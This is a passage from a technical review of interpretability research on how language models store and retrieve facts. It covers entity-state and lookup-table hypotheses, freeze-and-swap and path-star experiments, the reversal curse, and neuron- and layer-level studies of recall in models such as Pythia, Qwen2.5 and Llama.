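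Another experiment measured the smallest dimension d that gave 95 percent accuracy as the number of subjects increased from 128 to 32,768, with the number of relations fixed at eight. With learned embeddings, each doubling of the number of subjects added a roughly constant number of dimensions, as Theorem 4.1 predicts. In the control, the required dimension grew in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had 64 neurons, and in proportion to its square root when the MLP had 4d neurons. Both rates follow if each fact requires a fixed number of MLP weights, since the total number of weights is proportional to d with 64 neurons and to d² with 4d neurons.

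The trained models use much smaller embeddings than the theorem's construction, which would use 1,153 numbers per embedding for 16 relations. A 64-dimensional embedding has only four numbers per relation. The trained embeddings therefore can't be made of long, separate codes of +1 and −1, though each could still be a sum with one part for each relation.

The theory's predictions also held for questions that take several steps. With 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models with learned embeddings answered questions of up to four steps almost perfectly if they wrote out each intermediate answer. Without the intermediate answers, accuracy fell sharply as the numbers of steps and relations grew. The control failed in nearly all cases, even when it wrote out the intermediate answers.

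### Reading and swapping single attributes

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a subject's embedding is a sum of attributes. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the vector of its attribute, using some subjects to fit the map and others to test it. The maps were almost perfect in every model with enough capacity. A map for "country" that was fitted without Paris can recover France from the embedding of Paris only if the embeddings of all subjects encode country in the same format.

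In the control, the maps did no better than chance. This was inevitable because the embeddings were random numbers drawn independently of the facts, but it confirms that the method does not detect information about the facts in embeddings that contain none.

A successful readout does not show that the MLP uses the attribute, so the researchers also changed attributes one at a time. Suppose that the map for "country" converts the embedding of Paris into the vector for France. To move Paris to Japan, they compute the smallest change to the embedding that the map converts into the difference between Japan and France. They then measure how often the model gives the new attribute for that relation (A) and how often its answers for all other relations stay the same (C). The selectivity of the swap is

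selectivity = √(A · C)

A swap that always changes the country but preserves only a quarter of the other answers has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity was high in all models with enough capacity. The scores somewhat overstate selectivity because the researchers restricted each map to its strongest directions, tried several cut-offs and kept the best result. Still, if a model used the embedding only to identify Paris, the embedding would have no separate part for the country that a swap could change.

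This result fits Hypothesis B. It can't show whether the state is coherent, because training on random facts doesn't teach a model to change one attribute along with another.

### Replacing every fact

The most direct test of what the MLP contains is to keep it and change all the facts. The freeze-and-swap test of Ravfogel and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a model on one set of facts and fit the linear map for each relation.
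2. Freeze the whole model except for the subject embeddings.
3. Draw a new random pairing for every relation, so that Paris might now be in Peru and on the Danube.
4. Compute a new embedding for each subject, from which the old maps read the new attributes as closely as possible.
5. Ask the model for every new fact, without any further training.

The fourth step uses the formula

s = t W⁺

Here t contains the subject's new attribute vectors in a row, W contains the maps for all relations side by side, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which gives the best approximate solution when no exact one exists.

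A pure lookup table must fail this test because its MLP still contains the old entries, which don't depend on the new facts. If the new vector for Paris happens to match an old key, the model returns an old attribute, and if it matches none, the output is noise. Either way, the answer is right about once in 4,096 tries. A selector passes because it extracts the part for "country" from any embedding, whatever country is there.

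The models with learned embeddings passed the test, while the control stayed near chance. Ravfogel and colleagues plot the accuracies and describe them in the text only as "substantial". Even a perfect selector might score below 100 percent, because with 16 relations and 128 dimensions, each new embedding has to satisfy 2,048 equations with 128 numbers and can encode the new attributes only approximately.

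The control's failure shows that the procedure doesn't itself supply the answers, but it doesn't show that the control's MLP is a lookup table. The control's fitted maps contain no usable structure, so the fourth step produces essentially random embeddings, and any MLP would fail on them. The failure also depends on the ban on further training. When the researchers retrained the control's subject embeddings on the new facts and kept its MLP frozen, accuracy became high in some settings. An MLP that learned to work with random embeddings can therefore also handle new facts, as long as training can adapt the embeddings to it.

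In Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), replacing the whole MLP also changes the facts the model recalls. A transformer can therefore store facts in either the embeddings or the MLP, and the freeze-and-swap result describes where they ended up when training could change both.

### Errors in models that are too small

Models without enough room for all the facts make mistakes, and the two kinds of storage should produce different ones. If an embedding is a sum of attributes squeezed into too few dimensions, the parts for different relations overlap and the MLP can't separate them. When asked for Vienna's language, such a model would tend to answer with another attribute of Vienna, such as Austria or the Danube. Ravfogel and colleagues counted these errors in models with 16 relations:

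| Embeddings | Dimension | Accuracy | Errors that give the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation | Median rank of the correct answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |
| Random guessing | | | 0.37% | about 2,048 |

At an accuracy of about 57 percent, this confusion accounted for 84 percent of errors with learned embeddings and 39 percent with frozen ones. It also appeared in the model's probabilities. At 48 dimensions, the model gave 36 percent of its probability to the correct attribute, 34 percent to the subject's 15 other attributes, and only 30 percent to the remaining 4,080 candidates.

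The models also occasionally gave the attribute of a subject whose embedding was among the ten nearest to that of the subject in question. Such answers made up 2.7 percent of errors in the learned model with 48 dimensions and 0.5 percent in the frozen model with 256 dimensions. The latter is close to the 0.24 percent expected from guessing.

The 39 percent in the control is far above chance, so this confusion alone is not evidence of an entity state. A lookup table can also produce it, because its keys for Vienna's language and Vienna's river share the vector for Vienna, and a crowded memory will sometimes return the river instead of the language. The evidence for an entity state is the size of the difference at equal accuracy, and that difference is even larger in the weakest models (78 against 10 percent).

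This test would be hard to repeat on a large language model. In the experiment, all relations share the same set of possible answers, so "Danube" is a possible language. A model trained on text has learned that "speaks" is followed by the name of a language, which would hide most such confusions. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that some factual errors in large models, such as naming the wrong capital, may have a similar cause, but they have not tested this.

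### Finding the start of a path

Unlike Ravfogel and colleagues, whose random facts have no connections for a model to discover, Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave their models facts that together form a graph. They asked about connections that no single fact contains. In their path-star graph, many separate paths of equal length lead out from a root, and each ends in a leaf. The nodes have arbitrary labels, so one path might run from the root through 17, 4 and 92, and another through 63, 8 and 35.

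The model was trained on two kinds of example. The first taught it every edge in the graph, in both directions, so that given 4, for instance, it learned to produce 92 or 17. The second gave it a leaf and trained it to produce the path from the root to that leaf. The researchers used only some of the leaves to train the path task (75 percent in one main experiment) and tested on the rest, so the model had seen every edge of a test path but never the whole path.

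Most of such a path is easy to produce, because once the model has written 17, it can follow the edges to 4 and then 92. The first node after the root is difficult because the model has to get from 92 to 17 before it has written anything. In the strictest version of the experiment, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the model to predict only this first node. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, its accuracy on unseen paths was as high as 100 percent, while the chance of guessing correctly was one divided by the number of paths. The models also succeeded on paths of 6 to 10 steps, and Mamba, a sequence model that does not use attention, performed similarly.

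A lookup table contains enough information for this task, since the model could look up the node before 92, then the node before that, and so on. But this procedure is hard to learn. Training improves a model by small changes that reduce its errors, but a procedure that gets nine of ten lookups right still ends at the wrong node and scores no better than a guess. The number of possible procedures grows exponentially with the length of the path, and almost all of them score equally badly. Intermediate rewards or shorter practice paths would help, but the experiment provides neither.

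Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is an intuition. Existing proofs mostly show that some function of this type is hard to learn, not that this particular one is. Two observations support the argument. Models with frozen embeddings failed at the task, and in earlier work, models failed to trace paths through even tiny graphs when the prompt listed the edges.

The trained models succeed because a leaf's embedding is closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. The model can therefore replace the long chain of lookups with one comparison, choosing the root's neighbour most similar to the leaf.

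### Why the geometry appears

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same arrangement of embeddings in models trained on the edges alone, so the path task is not needed to produce it. When they then trained these models on the first-node task, accuracy on unseen paths was again high.

The models had enough room for a lookup table. On tiny graphs, the researchers froze the embeddings and trained a single layer between them, and the otherwise unchanged model stored all the edges. The geometry also appeared in wide models trained without weight decay or dropout, two techniques that discourage a network from memorising.

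Training does not always find the geometry sooner than a lookup table. On a tiny path-star graph, a wide model had a working lookup table after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100.

The remaining candidate explanation was compactness, since training often favours simpler solutions. In a path-star graph, the number of edges is about the same as the number of nodes, so a list of edges takes little more space than a list of positions. The lookup table is calculated to be at most twice as complex as the geometry, measured by either the number of bits or the size of the weights.

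These arguments rule out the basic versions of the four explanations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler measure of simplicity might still work as an explanation, and the comparisons of capacity and speed come mostly from very small graphs.

They make some progress with an even simpler network, which uses one embedding table for both input and output, with no layer in between. It can't form an ordinary lookup table. When the network is trained on edges, its embeddings line up with the graph's leading eigenvectors. These are patterns of values that change slowly from one node to the next, so they reflect the graph's overall shape. This happens even when the embeddings have more dimensions than the graph has nodes. The transformers' geometry is similar but less orderly, and the researchers conjecture that transformers mix it with some associative memory. It is still unknown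 why a deeper network develops the geometry at all, since it could use a lookup table alone.

The result counts against the part of Hypothesis A that treats entries as unrelated, because facts the model learned one by one changed the embeddings of nodes several steps away. The result is weaker evidence about readers, since a node has no separate attributes to extract.

### The reversal curse

Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to teach their models each edge in both directions because language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported this well-known failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities by randomly pairing names and descriptions that GPT-4 had written. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the name always came first for one group of people, as in "Daphne Barrington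 is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", while the description always came first for a separate group. A model that has learned the Barrington sentence can complete it from her name, but tends to fail when asked who directed the film.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. Most facts are rare, so many appear in only one order even in a text collection the size of the internet. The researchers trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

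The direction of training seems to cause much of the failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure partly to the training objective, and *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found no such failure in BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The sentence about Barrington therefore trains BERT to predict the film from the name and the name from the film.

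The reversal curse was still a practical obstacle in the path-star experiments, which appeared in 2025 and 2026. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that reversed edges were critical for success in the path task on large graphs, though the geometry formed without them on small graphs.

If a model stored its knowledge as a graph whose edges it could follow in either direction, then after learning that Barrington directed the film, it could also say who directed the film. The reversal curse is strong evidence against that kind of storage. It also counts against the simplest form of geometric memory, which would not show the curse because a dot product is the same in both orders. Real transformers can avoid this symmetry, for instance by using separate vectors for a token as input and as output.

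The curse does not count against an entity state. After training on the Barrington sentence, her state contains the film:

e(Barrington) = u(directed: A Journey Through Time) + …

A question about the film starts from the film's state, which doesn't include Barrington. To answer it, the model would have to search the states of all the people it has learned about for one that contains the film, which is a different operation from reading an attribute. Even a coherent entity state wouldn't help, because coherence concerns only the attributes of a single entity.

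A lookup table has the same limitation. Multiplying an associative memory's matrix by a key gives the value, but recovering the key from the value would require the transposed matrix, which the network doesn't apply. All three hypotheses therefore predict the reversal curse for a model that has seen a fact in only one direction, so observing it doesn't help distinguish between them.

### What random facts leave out

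In small models, training can produce an entity state with a generic reader. It did so in the setting of Ravfogel and colleagues, even though a lookup table was also possible at higher dimensions. However, several features of that setting favour this outcome.

In these experiments, every subject has its own row in the embedding table, unlike most names in a large model. This makes the table a lookup by entity before training starts, and training only has to fill in the rows. The experiments therefore can't distinguish Hypothesis B from Hypothesis C.

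Ravfogel and colleagues moved closer to ordinary language by training a one-layer model on roughly 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. The sentences covered 42 relations, each in five wordings. The model memorised almost everything (99.4 percent). Linear maps from the subject's embeddings predicted the first word of the attribute correctly for 71 percent of unseen subjects. The figure was over 97 percent when each entity had a single token. Tokenisation therefore affects how well linear maps can read attributes, even with the same kind of facts.

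The figure in the first version fell from 71 to 52 percent after the transformer layer. Ravfogel and colleagues explain the drop by the model's task at that token, which is to predict the next word of the sentence, not the attribute. A one-layer network also has no further layers where enrichment could happen.

Random facts also lack the correlations that might make an entity state coherent. Some real facts appear millions of times and others once, whereas the small models saw all their facts about equally often. A large model might store common facts in one form and rare ones in another.

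Finally, the swaps and the freeze-and-swap test require knowing where the state is stored. In the one-layer models it is in the embedding table, which researchers can overwrite without changing anything else. A pretrained model with dozens of layers has no such clear boundary, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of storage in such a model. Ravfogel and colleagues note that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

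## Neurons and layers: where pretrained models look facts up

To test how a pretrained model uses a fact, researchers first have to find where the model retrieves it. In 2022, Dai and colleagues searched for individual neurons that each express one fact, which they called knowledge neurons. As the blog post *Knowledge Neurons* outlines, the method takes several wordings of a fact and calculates how much each neuron contributes to the answer in each wording. Neurons that score highly throughout count as the fact's knowledge neurons, which is close to a literal version of Hypothesis A. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues objected that the same methods can also edit how a model handles grammar, so their success is little evidence about knowledge in particular. They called the idea an oversimplification at best. Researchers still use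 knowledge neurons as a measuring tool. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues used them to trace whether a model recalls the facts it needs for a reasoning question.

### A lookup in five layers

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain an entire lookup instead of finding individual neurons. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Athletes suit this purpose because a first name or surname alone rarely determines the sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but it doesn't follow that someone called Michael Duncan does.

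The Google DeepMind team started with several thousand athletes and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. The team acknowledges that this filter lets in some lucky guesses. Every prompt began with an example about golf to indicate that the answer should be a sport.

The researchers then removed one part of the model after another and checked whether it still produced the right sport. A single attention head in layer 16 is mainly responsible for reading out the sport. When they replaced everything from that layer on with a linear readout built from the head's own weights, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. Applied to much earlier layers, the same readout reached about 90 percent by layer 6. For processing the name, attention matters mainly in layers 0 and 1, where it brings the first name to the position of the surname.

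For athletes with two-token names, this leaves a simple circuit that adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname and passes the sum through the MLPs of layers 2 to 6. These five layers identify the sport with 86 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The circuit doesn't use a relation, so it is a lookup keyed on the name alone, as in Hypothesis C.

How the five layers perform this lookup proved much harder to explain. The team's simplest hypothesis was that each neuron works as an AND gate for a set of athletes. A neuron might respond when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and then add everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. Each neuron would serve many athletes and each athlete would have many neurons, so that mistakes by individual neurons cancel out. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all of them failed:

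- The five layers should work independently of one another. In fact, cutting the connections between them reduced performance, especially the connections that start at layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The researchers took nine facts about Michael Jordan and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over all athletes, one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact said almost nothing about its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between two years, 1984 for the NBA draft and 1992 for the Olympics.
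- The neurons that feed the reading head should combine the two names themselves. In the median case, only about 23 percent of the effect that depends on the full name arose in this way. Most of it came from neurons that received an already combined signal.

A second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", is that the first layers scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to all others, and later layers look that vector up. This would fit the theory of associative memory, in which similar keys cause cross-talk. Adding the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan" gives a poor key, because the sum overlaps with the key for every other Michael.

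The results did not fit pure scrambling, which would process known and unknown names alike and prevent a linear probe from detecting the sport until the lookup. MLP outputs were larger for known names, and probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a bigger step between layers 4 and 5. The layers do scramble names to some extent, though. On a scale where 0 means the output is still a sum of two parts and 100 percent means swapping surnames gives something unrelated, most MLP outputs scored 60 to 70 percent, compared with 20 to 40 percent for layers with shuffled weights. The team concluded that a partial version of the hypothesis may be true but is very hard to falsify.

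One neuron in layer 5 responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes and pushes the model's answer towards baseball. Fixing it at its average activation raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron also responds to unrelated phrases in Wikipedia articles.

These results rule out the version of Hypothesis C in which one set of neurons returns all of an entity's attributes together, but not C itself. Separate neurons can respond to the same name and each add a different attribute, and their outputs still sum to one vector. Such a lookup would have separate entries for separate facts, as in Hypothesis A, but would not need a relation to retrieve them. The baseball neuron shows how such an entry could serve many athletes.

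### Why a lookup may have no simpler explanation

After this failure, the Google DeepMind team asked whether the kind of explanation it wanted exists. It distinguished microfeatures, which apply to one example or a few closely related ones (such as "is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which apply to many examples (such as "has the first name George").

A network that generalises builds on macrofeatures. For example, an image classifier can detect edges, which also help it classify images it has never seen. In pure memorisation, no available macrofeature helps. The fact that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

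Each neuron in the circuit has some activation for every athlete, so one can always describe the neuron as a list of activations, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The circuit's output is a sum of such lists. The team argues that a pure memorisation task allows no better description, because a shorter one would need a macrofeature that predicts the answer, and if such a feature existed, the task would not be pure memorisation. Explaining the circuit would therefore require writing out its whole table.

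The argument is plausible, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise that no macrofeature helps. Any network with a finite set of inputs can be described as a sum of lists, so this description is no more evidence of memorisation than the key-value formula is. The premise is only roughly true of athletes, since a probe on the sum of the two name vectors, before any of the five layers has run, already identifies the sport in about 50 percent of cases.

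Google DeepMind calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". In some of them, two facts are each arbitrary but predict each other. For example, an athlete's league predicts their sport, since everyone in the NBA plays basketball. Memorising the two facts together should take less space than memorising them separately, and a coherent entity state would make that saving.

Even if the argument is right, it applies only to how the lookup works internally. The lookup's output can still have a simple structure, as it does in Pythia, where the same linear readout works for nearly all the athletes.

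### Neurons for one entity

All wordings of one fact have the same subject, so a search for knowledge neurons can also pick up neurons that respond to the subject regardless of the fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for such subject neurons by keeping the entity fixed and varying the attribute. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

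Their prompts have the form "The location of Donald Trump" or "The role of Donald Trump". For each MLP neuron, they record the activation at the last token of the name and convert it into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. The stability score of a neuron is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A high score requires an activation that is both strong and consistent across prompts. If z is 8 on one prompt and 10 on another, the mean is 9, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 81. If z is instead 2 on one and 16 on the other, the mean is still 9, but the standard deviation is 7 and the score is about 12. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that entity.

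Yona and colleagues applied this to 200 entities, mainly countries, cities, famous people and films. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99 percent of the candidates were in the first six layers. The score isn't biased toward any layer, so this concentration is a property of the model.

To test whether recall depends on these neurons, the researchers multiplied their activations by factors as low as −3. With the candidate for Barack Obama at −3, a normalised measure of recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test, meaning that recall of their own entity dropped substantially and the model otherwise kept working. The test is harsher than switching a neuron off, because a factor of −3 reverses the neuron's usual output and triples its size. This might disrupt recall even if the model could recall the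 same facts with the neuron off.

An injection experiment tested the reverse. The researchers replaced an entity's name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to the average over many entities, and then activated that entity's cell. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely tokens. By this standard, the model could answer 109 of 262 questions when they contained the real name. Injection recovered 63.3 percent of these 109 answers. The average vector alone recovered 1.8 percent, as did activating a different entity's cell.

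The contrast is striking, but Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may make the result too optimistic. For each entity, they tried nine strengths, up to 200 times the cell's normal departure from the average, and kept the best. The results for the wrong cells still show that a strong push in an arbitrary direction is not enough.

Different names for an entity usually lead to the same cell, as with most misspellings of Barack Obama, "FBI" and its full form, and Paris in several scripts. Such a cell can't be responding only to a particular string of tokens. But the published list also assigns one cell to both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, another to Japan and the Empire of Japan, and a third to Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so some cells may respond to that word instead of the entity. A shared last word can't be the whole explanation,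 though, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells.

The evidence is much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 models. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B also has early candidates, but only 42 entities remained after the researchers applied the same kinds of checks. In other families the candidates lie deeper, and few pass both tests:

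| Model | Entities that pass the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, entities for which injection works |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo-7B, suppression also reduced recall for the control entity, so its cells may be less specific than the table suggests.

The choice of entities also matters, because all 200 are popular and Yona and colleagues say the effects are clearest for popular entities. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly 19,000 neurons per layer, so its first six layers have fewer than 120,000. That is far too few for every person, place and film in its training text to have its own neuron, so rare entities must share neurons.

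Where entity cells exist, they fit Hypothesis C well. Suppressing one weakens recall of several facts about one entity, as C predicts. Hypothesis A predicts that only a single fact would weaken, and Hypothesis B predicts that one relation would weaken across many entities. In injection experiments, a single neuron can also select the right entity for the rest of the network.

But entity cells don't prove C. A cell in layer 2 might write only an identifier for Obama. Later layers could then combine this identifier with the relation and look up each fact separately, as in A, and suppressing the cell would still impair recall of all the facts about him. Yona and colleagues themselves describe the cells as access points to knowledge spread over other parts of the network. Deciding between the two readings requires examining what the vector at the name contains after the early layers.

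The cells are also hard to reconcile with the Michael Jordan experiment, where different neurons mattered for different facts. A strong entity cell in layers 2 to 6 would have affected all nine facts and made the effects correlate. The two studies used different models, and entity cells vary a lot between models, so Pythia may lack one for Jordan. Qwen2.5-7B may also have an early cell that identifies an entity and later neurons that add its attributes one by one.

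### What builds up at the end of a name

In their 2023 study of recall, Geva and colleagues examined the contents of the name's vector in GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they selected about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. To see what a vector contains, they treated it as if it were the output of the last layer and listed the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They then calculated what they call the attribute rate, the share of these tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring very common words.

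At the last token of the name, the attribute rate rises through the layers to nearly 50 percent, well above the rate at other positions. In GPT-J, for instance, the vector for Joe Montana ranks "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" near the top. The average of the name's token embeddings has a much lower attribute rate, 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J.

Geva and colleagues also zeroed the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last token of the name and measured the attribute rate in later layers. Removing early MLP outputs in GPT-2 cut the rate at layer 40 by about 88 percent on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent. For these names, most of the related words therefore come from the MLP layers rather than the embeddings, which favours C over B. This result also counts against the strictest form of A, in which the vector only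 identifies the entity.

The attribute rate measures association, though, rather than knowledge of facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The top 50 tokens also don't reliably include the attribute needed to complete the prompt. When attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the name's vector was about 1,000.

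To trace how information leaves the name, the researchers blocked the final token from attending to it in a range of neighbouring layers and measured the change in the answer's probability. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced this probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test with English and non-English prompts and found less separation, with information from both the name and the relation reaching the final token between layers 10 and 20.

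In 68.2 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the model's answer was the top-ranked word for a vector that at least one attention layer added to the final token. The same was true of MLP layers in 31.3 percent. When Geva and colleagues made the attention layers use an early version of the name's vector, extraction fell by up to half, so the attention heads depend on what enrichment adds.

Some heads seem to contribute facts stored in their own weights, in addition to passing on what the state contains. The researchers multiplied token embeddings by each head's weights to see which words the head would produce for a given name. In 30.2 percent of GPT-2's extraction events, and 39.3 percent of GPT-J's, some head produced the right attribute directly from one of the name's tokens. A few heads contain hundreds of these token-attribute pairs. The method is approximate because in a real run the heads receive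 enriched vectors, not raw embeddings.

### Heads that respond to questions nobody asked

If the vector at the name contains many attributes, the model has to select the right one. *Summing Up the Facts*, by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, shows that much of this selection happens by addition. The researchers mainly studied Pythia 2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations. Each attention head adds a vector at the final token, which raises or lowers the score of every possible answer. The researchers calculated these contributions and separated them by the token the head read.

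Subject heads read the name and extract the same attributes whatever the question is. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads read the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final token also raise the scores of a whole category without favouring the correct member.

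A model can combine several mechanisms to recall a fact, and none of them has to find the answer alone. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", "France" ranks first because both the subject and the relation support it. "Belgium" ranks second, a country with no connection to the tower, and "Paris" ranks third, which fits the tower but isn't a country. Combining support this way closely resembles the attention-only network of Nichani and colleagues, which fails when two of a subject's attributes belong to the same category. A real model presumably needs more selective ways to read out attributes in such cases.

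Subject heads are stronger evidence for an entity state than a trained probe would be, because they are the model's own components and extract attributes other than the one requested. A table with one entry for each subject-relation pair should not produce "basketball" when the question is about a country. But the study is small and covers only well-known facts in simple categories such as sports and countries. The boundary between the types of head is also partly arbitrary. A head counts as a subject head if its contribution from the name is more than ten times its contribution from the relation.

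### Prompts that name the relation first

In all 106 of these prompts, the subject comes before the relation. This limits what they can show about the state, because whatever a causal transformer stores at "Michael Jordan" can't depend on the question that follows, regardless of the model's weights.

The presence of attributes at the name is still informative, because the model could have stored only an identifier there and done the lookup at the final token. But it doesn't by itself show that the model has a general-purpose representation of Jordan. The question comes after the name, so any lookup in the layers above the name has to cover every likely question. The collection of attributes could therefore result from word order rather than from how the model organises its knowledge.

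A prompt such as "The sport played by Michael Jordan is" distinguishes these possibilities because it gives the relation before the name. If the model then retrieves only the sport, it builds the broad state only when it doesn't yet have the relation. If it also retrieves Jordan's country and team, which this prompt doesn't need, the state is more general-purpose, since the model builds it even when the relation is already given.

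There is little direct evidence on this point. Geva and colleagues split their blocking experiment by word order and found that information about the subject reaches the final token in the same layers whether the subject or the relation comes first. Blocking the relation did more damage, and over a wider range of layers, when the relation came first. They explain this as a general sensitivity of GPT models to the first token of a text. But they did not split the attribute rate by word order, so the experiment shows when the information moves but not whether word order changes the contents of the vector at the name.

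*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) tested two templates that put the relation before the subject, including "Tell me that the <relation> of <subject> is". The relation still influenced the final token earlier than the subject did, but by a smaller margin than in prompts where the subject came first.

The athlete study provides more relevant evidence. Its prompts began with a line about golf, so the model had a strong hint that the question would be about sport before it reached the athlete's name. The researchers also gave the model the name alone, and the readout still found the sport, with only slightly lower accuracy. Pythia therefore looks up an athlete's sport whether or not the prompt suggests that it will matter. The reverse test would check whether a hint about sport stops the model from looking up the athlete's country.

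Yona and colleagues found entity cells with prompts that put the relation before the name. A cell that responds equally to "The location of Paris" and "The history of Paris" is unaffected by the relation. These cells also restored answers to questions that put the relation before the placeholder. At least in Qwen2.5-7B, part of the processing of a name seems independent of the question even when the question could affect it. But the stability score selects the steadiest neuron out of more than half a million, so it doesn't measure how many others change with the relation.

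Context can influence enrichment in other cases. Niwa and colleagues used prompts about Cristiano Ronaldo that included a year, which is context but not a relation. When they blocked attention from the player's name to the year in the early layers, the prediction became worse.

These findings support the view that a model retrieves common attributes by default and that context can modify what it retrieves. They don't yet show how much of the entity state remains when the model knows the question in advance.

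### Several layers for each fact

Hypotheses B and C are easiest to picture if enrichment ends at some layer with a complete vector, which every reader then uses. Hochman and colleagues tested whether this happens in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 prompts per model. Most of the prompts name the relation first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They compared the two word orders but found no strong trend, possibly because one of the groups was small.

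They first tested when the model finishes processing the name. They took the name's vector after a given layer and reused it unchanged in all later layers. On average, the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly was 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. After that layer, the model doesn't need to process the name further to give this particular fact.

The researchers next search for the smallest set of layers that the name has to pass through. In the Merkel example, the chosen layers process her name in sequence, each receiving the output of the one before. In the layers between them, the researchers insert vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" and not "English", it doesn't need the skipped layers. The search is greedy, skipping as many layers as it can at each step.

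Recalling a typical fact required about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, not counting the embedding. These layers were often not adjacent. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 percent in Llama. Like the five MLP layers in Pythia, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in a single layer.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue past the layer where the model normally finishes. In 80.1 percent of cases in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen, they found a second set of layers that also produced the answer. These alternative paths are longer and end much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, the early part of one path worked with the late part of the other. It is unclear whether the models normally use the alternative paths or do so only under the intervention. Because these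 paths exist, a layer may still play a part in recall even if removing it does no harm.

The most important results for the entity-state account concern the vector at the end of the normal path. When the researchers replaced that vector and all later ones with those for Bill Gates, the model lost the right answer in over 99 percent of cases, so the vector is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, they kept it in all later layers and replaced everything before it. Llama then failed in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56 percent.

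Part of this failure may come from conflicting rather than missing information. In the test, later tokens can still attend to the early layers, which represent Bill Gates, and this may interfere with the information about Merkel from later layers. The researchers also placed Merkel's final vector in every layer, which removes the conflict. Llama still failed in 37 percent of cases and Qwen in 63 percent. Early layers do not normally receive vectors in such a late format, which may itself cause some failures, so the size of the failure is uncertain. Still, in many cases the final vector alone was not enough to replace the whole sequence.

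A further test by Hochman and colleagues suggests why. They checked whether later tokens need to read the correct name from a layer on the path, or whether the layer only has to pass its result to higher layers. In about half of Llama's normal paths and 64 percent of Qwen's, later tokens had to read from at least one layer on the path. In about 15 percent of all paths, they had to read from layer 0, before the model could have looked up the attribute. At that depth, later tokens may be reading simpler information, such as the words of the name or the fact that it belongs to a person.

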